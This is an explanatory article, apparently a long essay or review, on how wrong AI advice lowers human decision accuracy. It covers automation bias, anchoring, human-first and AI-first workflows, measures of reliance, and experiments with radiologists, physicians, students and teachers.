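# How wrong AI advice lowers human accuracy, and whether judging first prevents it

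## How a person and an AI share a decision

Prisons, courts, hospitals and benefit offices increasingly let an AI system assess a case before a person decides it. For example, a prison official opens an inmate's file and sees that the software has rated the inmate's risk of reoffending as high, with one button to confirm the rating and another to modify it. Confirming takes one click, while modifying also requires the official to choose a different rating. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiments on a screen of this kind from RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons use. They pointed out that the official only keeps or changes the system's judgement, without ever stating their own.

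Researchers call a decision process human-in-the-loop when an AI system contributes an assessment and a person must approve, change or make the decision. Institutions that adopt it usually assume that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1990s, first on cockpit automation and more recently on medical and legal AI. Wrong advice often leaves people less accurate than their unaided accuracy, meaning how often they are right on the same cases without AI advice. Right advice often makes them more accurate. When the advice appears can also change how much it sways them.

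Legal scholars tend to use the phrase more narrowly. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". This definition excludes an engineer who designs the system and a manager who oversees the whole process. They consider the definition misleading, since many other people shape what an algorithm does, but they adopt it because most regulators think in those terms.

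### Why institutions want a person there

The most obvious reason to involve a person is to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent them questionnaires and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. If the two sets of cases were comparable, human review greatly reduced the error rate but still left it high.

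A person may also have facts that the software lacks. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is available if there are complications, while the physician knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

People who lose money or liberty because of a decision want reasons for it, and an official can give satisfying ones where many AI systems cannot. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. They add that an official could make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons given are inaccurate.

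Institutions also want someone to hold responsible, and some laws now require a human overseer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) contrasts the responsibility of an identified, licensed clinician with responsibility for an algorithm's output, which is spread across developers, hospitals and users. Putting a named person at the end of the process settles who is responsible, at least formally. Crootof and colleagues consider this fair when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes a "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect. Elish's related term is "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by leaving the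 operator to take the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly criticises "scapegoating", because many failures of these set-ups are outside the human's control.

A person can serve some of these purposes without serving the others. An official who clicks confirm on every file corrects no errors, but still gives the decision a human face and a signature. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for the human, including slowing the process down and preserving somebody's job, and several of them don't require accuracy. The presence of a person is therefore poor evidence that anyone is catching errors. Agudo and colleagues note that to catch errors, the person needs skill, experience, motivation and time, some understanding of how the system works, and the ability to disagree with it. It presumably also helps if the person has their own view to compare with the system's,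 and whether they have one depends partly on the order of the steps.

### Four ways to order the steps

Suppose that one official has to judge one file, and that an AI system can judge it too.

In an AI-first workflow, the official sees the AI's rating of a file before recording any view, then accepts or changes that rating. The procedure does not require the official to read the evidence, so they may read it closely or hardly at all. The confirm-and-modify screen works this way, and Agudo and colleagues describe this sequence as the usual one in the public sector. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite research in which people decided faster and felt more confident when the AI went first. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making*, reviewed the research on AI-assisted decisions and found mostly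 simple exchanges between person and machine, with little support for real interaction.

A human-first workflow makes the official record a judgement before the AI's assessment appears, and then allows a revision. Psychologists had a version of this long before AI, the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" answers, hears from an "advisor" and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, ran its trials in this form:

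1. Participants read a profile of a person.
2. They made a two-way prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale.
3. They saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features it highlighted, which showed that they had read it.
4. They predicted again and rated their confidence again.

At step 2 the participant makes a prediction from the profile alone. By step 4 they have also seen the AI's answer and their own earlier prediction. Recording both predictions lets a researcher see the effect of the advice. An AI-first workflow records no prediction made without the AI, so if an official confirms a wrong rating, nobody can tell from the file whether the rating misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone.

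When the AI gives advice only on request, the official chooses the order. The file appears without the AI's rating, and the official can ask to see it. Some officials will decide after seeing only the evidence, and others after seeing the AI's answer as well. An official who asks at once is in effect working AI-first. One who thinks for ten minutes before asking is working in something like the human-first order, but doesn't record a first answer. To know which happened, an institution has to log the requests and their timing.

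Another option is to keep the AI's answer from the official altogether. The official and the AI judge the file independently, and a fixed rule turns their answers into a decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree. If the official and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The AI's answer influences neither person's judgment. The argument for this design is that people who receive advice have to tell good advice from bad, which they may not do well, whereas here they only have to judge the file. The design takes some extra staff time whenever the answers differ. It also means the first official can't use the AI's answer to notice something they missed.

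### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Compliance means giving the same answer as the AI, whether or not that answer is right, so a high compliance rate is not a fault in itself.

Both errors need counting, because a workflow that reduces overreliance does not necessarily make anyone more accurate. In a made-up example, a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. An official who accepts all of its advice makes ten errors of overreliance and none of underreliance. A colleague who rejects half of the advice at random makes only five errors of overreliance, but also rejects 45 correct answers. The colleague may still get some of those 45 cases right, but not if there are only two possible answers and rejecting one means choosing the other.

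### Automation bias and its origins in the cockpit

Systematic work on overreliance began with aircraft. Pearson, Dror and colleagues recount in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* that automation moved pilots from active control to passive monitoring, and that pilots were expected to step in when the technology could not cope. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in work connected with NASA's Ames Research Center, named the risk automation bias. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass" cockpits fly scenarios with opportunities for automation-related errors. They described the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence, even when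 the recommendation is wrong.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka defines the two types of error that the bias produces. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong automated directive, either without checking it or despite contrary information. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Skitka measured both in a flight simulation with 80 undergraduates. Each had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, which happened 100 times in total. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that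 the gauges and map were always right.

Neither group of students was prompted on the six silent events. Those with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, and those without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84.

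Students guessed that the aid caught about 81 percent of events, when it caught 94 percent. They followed it despite underrating it, so ignorance of its limits does not explain these errors. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types. However, the participants were students at a desk with nothing at stake, and a correlation between attitudes and errors does not show what caused the errors. The comparison on the silent events is much stronger evidence, because the groups differed only in whether they had the aid.

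Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, later combined this work with research on complacency, in which operators monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias outside aviation, in AI-assisted decisions including medical diagnosis, and adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

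Omission errors are easy to forget when the screen always displays a rating. They matter most where an AI flags what people should examine. A radiologist may pass quickly over a scan with no mark on it, and an official may never open the file of an inmate the system did not flag.

### Deference and order

Anchoring comes from a different line of research. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how a value that people see early pulls their later judgement towards it, even if the value is irrelevant. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65, although people had no reason to trust the wheel's number.

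Anchoring differs from automation bias, which is deference to a source. A person who believes the machine is better than they are may follow it whether its answer comes early or late. Anchoring depends on the order in which information arrives, and a colleague's guess or a random number can cause it as well as an AI can. A screen that shows the AI's rating first makes both more likely, because the official sees the rating before anything else and may treat the system as an authority. Some researchers consider anchoring on AI output to be one form of automation bias.

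Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to measure automation bias and anchoring separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate available. To measure automation bias, they counted the cases in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate, which happened at a rate of about 7 percent. To measure anchoring, they used a statistical model of how strongly the AI's number and the expert's own earlier number each predicted the final estimate. The expert's own number was only slightly the stronger predictor.

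The 7 percent figure is easy to interpret because the experts had already shown that they could get those cases right. The anchoring result is less clear, because an expert who sensibly averaged two decent estimates would produce the same pattern, and the AI did improve performance overall. The study did not vary when the experts saw the AI's number, so it cannot separate the effect of order from ordinary use of advice.

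Pearson and colleagues found that people followed guidance about equally often whether they believed it came from an AI or from humans. The 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong half of the time. Their answers matched the guidance on about 48 faces with the AI label and 47 with the human label, a difference well within chance. However, among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other humans had no such effect in the human-guidance group.

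Judging first should weaken anchoring on the AI's answer, because the person forms a view before seeing it. It does less to prevent deference, since someone who trusts the AI more than themselves can still switch once they see its answer. A first judgement can also become an anchor and keep a person on a wrong answer when the AI's advice is good.

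## When advice raises accuracy and when it lowers it

AI advice raises average accuracy if the gains from right advice outweigh the losses from wrong advice. Suppose that advice adds G percentage points to people's unaided accuracy when it is right and costs them L points when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the average change is:

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when p is greater than L/(G + L).

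In the reasoning tests of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave found that accuracy rose 25 points when the AI was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong. At those rates, advice raises average accuracy only if the AI is right more than 15/40, or 37.5 percent, of the time. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time would raise average accuracy by 21 points, and one that is right 30 percent of the time would lower it by 3.

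An AI that is wrong more often than right can still help people, but only when they have a lot to gain. The gain from right advice (G) cannot exceed the share of cases that people get wrong alone, and the loss from wrong advice (L) cannot exceed the share they get right. For a specialist who is right 95 percent of the time, G is at most 5 points. If that specialist gains 3 points from right advice and loses 12 from wrong advice, the AI has to be right 80 percent of the time for the specialist to break even.

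The formula also weights all errors equally. If being misled does ten times as much harm as being corrected does good, L must be multiplied by ten, and Shaw and Nave's figures then give a break-even point of about 86 percent.

### Why the gain and the loss change

G and L depend partly on trust. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice, randomly labelled as coming from an AI or from other people. When the task was to identify the period of a painting, accuracy rose by 11.8 points with the AI label and by 7.1 with the human label. The random assignment means the label itself probably caused the difference. Two thirds of the participants thought AI was better at this task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.43) between people's stated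 trust in an AI and how often they followed its advice.

If more trust doubled both G and L, the break-even point would stay at 37.5 percent, but wrong advice would lower accuracy by twice as much. If people already accept nearly all of the right advice, however, more trust mostly makes them accept more wrong advice, which raises the break-even point.

Greater task difficulty could raise or lower L. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks to stronger overreliance. But people also get more of the hard cases wrong on their own, so wrong advice has fewer correct answers to overturn.

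Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite evidence that people quickly come to rely too much on very accurate automation and too little on unreliable automation. The pattern of an AI's errors may also affect reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart with help from two versions of an AI, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. Participants got better over time at deciding when to rely on the balanced version, but the skewed version disrupted that learning.

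An institution therefore can't measure G and L with one system and assume that they will hold for its more accurate replacement.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose that officials are 60 percent accurate on every kind of case without help, and that they use an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. If correct advice raises their accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15, their average accuracy rises by 17 points. The institution then buys a system that is right 95 percent of the time. The officials come to trust it and check less, so correct advice now raises their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. Their average accuracy is now 26.5 points above the unaided level, so the purchase looks like a success.

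When the new system errs, though, the officials are right only 20 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when the old system erred. Wrong advice now prevents 20 correct decisions per thousand files, down from 30, so it does less harm overall. But a person whose file the AI gets wrong has lost most of the protection that the official was supposed to provide.

These errors may also repeatedly affect the same kind of person. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, which may later overdiagnose dengue and miss more common diseases. If so, the patients it misdiagnoses would mostly be those with colds and influenza, and an average over all patients would not show this.

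### Four outcomes when the person and the AI disagree

A human-first workflow records the person's first answer, so researchers can use it to study disagreements between the person and the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) sorted these disagreements into four outcomes in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
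| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |

They left out cases in which the first answer matched the advice. An official who already considers an inmate high-risk and then confirms the AI's high rating might be relying on the AI or on their own reading of the file, and the decision is the same either way. Compliance rates are hard to interpret because they include all of these cases. If an official and an AI are each right 90 percent of the time on decisions with two options, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82 percent of files before either has seen the other's answer.

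Schemmer and colleagues turned the outcomes into two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they are wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. Someone who used advice perfectly would score 100 percent on both.

In this study, 199 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to right advice 30 percent of the time and resisted wrong advice 72 percent of the time. They therefore rejected right advice (underreliance) more often than they accepted wrong advice (overreliance), although most worries about human oversight are about overreliance. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5 percent to 53.9 percent.

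That small fall depends heavily on which reviews the researchers chose. If these participants were equally accurate alone whether or not the AI was right, their rates imply that correct advice raised accuracy by about 13 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 16. Advice would then raise average accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 54 percent of the time. The AI was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, and at that rate the same effects would have raised average accuracy by about 9 points. An experiment with a lot of wrong advice can measure the loss well, but its average result is a poor guide to workplaces where wrong advice is rare.

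In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define overreliance as following the AI in disagreements more often than a rational person with the same information would. They object to judging each case by whether the advice turned out to be right, because the person doesn't know that when deciding, and following an adviser that is usually right can be sensible even when it is wrong.

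Guo and colleagues distinguish the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. A person can follow advice at the ideal rate and still choose badly which advice to follow. This distinction explains why people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone in several experiments, which suggests that they followed it too little, even though most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice.

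### Following advice and telling right from wrong

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten decisions, seven of which the AI gets right. A person who follows the AI on seven decisions gets all ten right if those are the seven the AI got right, but only four right if they choose as badly as possible. If they can't tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is 58 percent.

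A person who can't tell an AI's right advice from its wrong advice can still become more accurate by following it more often, if the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time in a two-way decision, someone who always rejects its advice is right 30 percent of the time, and someone who always accepts it is right 70 percent of the time. Each increase of ten percentage points in how often a person accepts the advice adds four percentage points of accuracy, with no improvement in judgement. *Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection theory to represent the ability to tell right advice from wrong as the distance between two overlapping distributions, one for each kind of advice.

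Accuracy can therefore rise because people follow advice more often, because they get better at telling right advice from wrong, or both. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found an increase that came almost entirely from people following advice more often. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, some saw explanations, and some saw both.

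Accuracy was 61.8 percent when participants saw only the overall verdict and 66.9 percent when they also saw both additions. Participants who saw both additions followed right advice more often (77.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 percent, compared with 43.8). The gap between how often participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice was therefore similar, at 11.6 points with the verdict alone and 12.8 with both additions.

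Agreement between the separate verdicts seems to have persuaded people. When the photograph and specification verdicts matched, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0 percent of the time, up from 70.8) and override wrong advice less often (25.0 percent, down from 37.5). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts matched or not, so a match was no evidence that the advice was right.

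The evidence is weaker on wrong advice than on right advice, because only a quarter of the trials gave wrong advice. The drop in overriding was statistically significant for the separate verdicts but not for the explanations, which may have done less harm. Participants were paid a fixed amount, so they had no financial reason to check carefully. Even with the fuller screen, they did worse than the AI alone.

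Other changes to how an AI presents its advice have produced a similar tradeoff. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to accept right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice. The hotel-review experiment is a possible exception. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, people accepted right advice 39 percent of the time instead of 30, while their resistance to wrong advice fell only from 72 percent to 69, a difference that could be chance. This would mean that highlighting helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the gain in accepting right advice was only borderline statistically significant.

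### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from their first estimate to the advice that they move when revising:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official puts an inmate's chance of reoffending at 40 percent, sees that the AI's estimate is 80, and settles on 50. The official moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. A negative weight means moving away from it.

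The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. If the two are close, a small revision can produce a very large weight. An official who starts at 78, sees 80 and ends at 70 has a weight of −4. Researchers usually limit the weight to between −1 and 1. Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5, because some participants' confidence rose above the level given in the advice.

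An average weight can also mislead, because 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that one person in four adopted it and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people seem to decide first whether to use advice and then how far to move. Labeling the advice as AI or human mainly affected whether they used it.

Weight of advice measures how much someone follows advice, but not how well they tell good advice from bad. In the official's case, a weight of 0.25 was too low if the true value was 75. If the true value was 35, any movement towards the advice made the estimate worse.

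### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

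An institution that must keep a person in charge should compare its workflow with the person working alone. An institution that could automate the decision also needs to know how well the AI performs alone.

The results depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two at choosing among fixed options. It did slightly better at creating content such as text or images, though that gain could be chance.

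Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time without the AI and 90 percent with it, well above what either achieved alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the tasks differ in other ways.

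Most of the AI systems in that review were not generative, and all of the experiments are now more than three years old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The two reviews share few studies, so their similar results are good evidence that the pattern is not limited to older systems. However, the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the results varied widely between experiments.

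Both meta-analyses compare overall performance without separating right advice from wrong advice. People with AI advice did better on average than people working alone, but they may still have done much worse when the AI was wrong.

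## What wrong advice does to trained professionals

Much of the evidence on wrong advice comes from radiology. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

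Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

These drops overstate the damage that wrong advice did, because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. In the notation of the previous section, each drop is G + L, the gain from right advice plus the loss from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right on half of the images alone, then about 30 of their 60 lost points are help they didn't get. If they would have been right on 75 percent alone, wrong advice cost them about 55 points. (Both sums assume that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.)

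The researchers also simulated the AI by supplying the suggestions themselves, and the readings had no real consequences. Sánchez points out that the error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. He concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in routine screening.

### Comparisons with working alone

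Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did include a first session without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the last three sessions, each image carried the label "normal" or "abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. The radiologists believed the labels came from AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen them and had made 12 of the 90 wrong. The analysis covers only five radiologists because one partly saw through the cover story.

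The results for those 12 patients were as follows:

| Session | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "normal" (4 patients) | Unneeded scans when the label was wrongly "abnormal" (8 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The increase in missed cancers is large, but it comes from five radiologists and four patients, or 20 readings per session. The eight healthy patients seem to have been hard cases, since the radiologists wanted a scan for about half of them even without AI. The session without AI always came first, so the radiologists had already seen every image once before they saw the wrong labels. That should have made them more accurate, if anything, so the order probably doesn't explain the extra errors. When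 the labels were right, they did better than they had without AI.

Bernstein and colleagues also varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file or deleted. The radiologists ordered unneeded scans 86.0 percent of the time when they believed it would be kept, compared with 80.5 percent when they believed it would be deleted. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about two readings out of 40. The corresponding difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its answer is on record. The radiologists in the study faced no legal risk, so this motive might be stronger in a hospital.

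The effect of the boxes is harder to interpret. When the AI had labelled images with cancer as normal, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers in the session with boxes, even though those images had no box. Bernstein and colleagues think that boxes on other images may have saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes was always the last of the four, so familiarity with the images could also explain the improvement.

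Two other experiments tested what happens when a system fails to mark a cancer. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which one group read mammograms with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas, and another group read them without it. When the software missed a cancer, 21 percent of readings with the software found it, compared with 46 percent of readings without. In 2026 Taib and colleagues had ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpret 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 percent alone and 39 percent with the AI. The professionals in these studies made the same kind of omission error that Skitka measured in her flight simulation.

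A much larger study, of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, found a smaller loss. A biased AI that explained its advice lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

All of these researchers selected or planted errors to have enough to study. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* gives an idea of how often AI helps and how often it misleads when errors arise at their natural rate. First-year residents diagnosed children's injuries from radiographs, first alone and then with a real AI system. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 percent of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5 percent, so it helped almost three times as often as it misled. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100.

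### Physicians and students with language models

A radiology system marks an image or gives a rating, whereas a language model can produce a fluent argument for a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether physicians with AI training could resist such arguments when the arguments were wrong. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

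In an experiment in the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional resources. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored its list of possible diagnoses, use of evidence and proposed next steps.

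Physicians averaged a score of 84.9 percent with error-free recommendations and 73.3 percent with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 percent with flawed ones.

The harm in the cases with flawed advice was probably greater than 14 points, because the flawed group's average includes three cases with sound recommendations. If those three were unaffected, the difference in the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians may also not have seen the errors, since about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how often GPT-4o errs, though newer models presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

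Like the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the Qazi trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the 14-point difference may be a benefit from right advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult cases with or without GPT-4, and their median scores were 76 percent with it and 74 percent without. If right advice added as little in the Qazi trial, most of the 14 points came from physicians doing worse than they would have alone. However, the two trials used different cases and physicians, and the true benefit in the Goh trial could have been as much as 8 points.

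In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive no AI explanations, correct ones, or plausible but misleading ones. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions based on clinical cases, taken from the US medical licensing examination according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy compared with no explanation, and correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

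Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm novices on this task more than true ones help them. The harm is well supported, since the comparison is randomised and has the right baseline. The lack of benefit is less certain, because 111 students in three groups are too few to rule out a modest gain. In another randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than students working without one, and more accurately than the model by itself.

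### Is it a bias towards machines?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the Qazi trial shows how inaccurate information from any source affects a diagnosis, rather than demonstrating automation bias. Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, and the groups differed only in whether its recommendations contained errors. The same three errors from a textbook or a consultant might have lowered the scores just as much.

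The objection is right about what the trial can show, but whether it matters depends on what automation bias means. As defined earlier, it means following a machine without checking, whether or not the person trusts the machine more than a colleague. The scores alone can't show even that, because a physician who checked the recommendation carefully and still found it convincing would get the same low score as one who copied it.

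The best remedy depends on why physicians follow wrong advice. Teaching them about the weaknesses of AI might help if they trust machines too much, but if they are vulnerable to any confident and plausible adviser, they need a better way to check advice.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving people identical advice under different labels. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent under both labels. Pearson and colleagues' experiment with real and synthetic faces had much the same result among non-experts. Both results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

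The largest experiment of this kind had mixed results. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong. Teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out that the exercise deserved 8 (four correct) or 2 (one correct). Each teacher then gave their own mark.

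When the student deserved an 8, teachers' marks were off by 1.39 on average if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and by 1.59 if they thought an AI had. That difference of 0.20 marks is about 14 percent of the error with a colleague's suggestion. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raises it to 0.30 marks, or 22 percent. When the student deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference, so the teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the suggested mark was too low.

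Under both labels, the remaining error was larger than the difference between the labels. A teacher who accepted the 5 outright would have been 3 marks above the fair mark of 2, and on average teachers left around half of that error in place even when they attributed the 5 to a colleague. Some of the remaining error may reflect kindness rather than deference, because several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise from scratch, so it cannot separate the two.

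Goulas and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent. They asked teachers about the marker's ability only after the teachers had given their own marks, and teachers rated the human marker as more able than the AI in both the harsh and lenient scenarios.

Some professionals trust AI less than other evidence that is equally accurate. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish general practitioners written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians assessed each case before and after receiving diagnostic evidence, presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test result. Both were equally accurate, but physicians changed their beliefs 41 percent less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. The experiment compares AI with a familiar test rather than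 a colleague, so it doesn't directly answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it is evidence against the idea that physicians defer to anything that comes from a machine.

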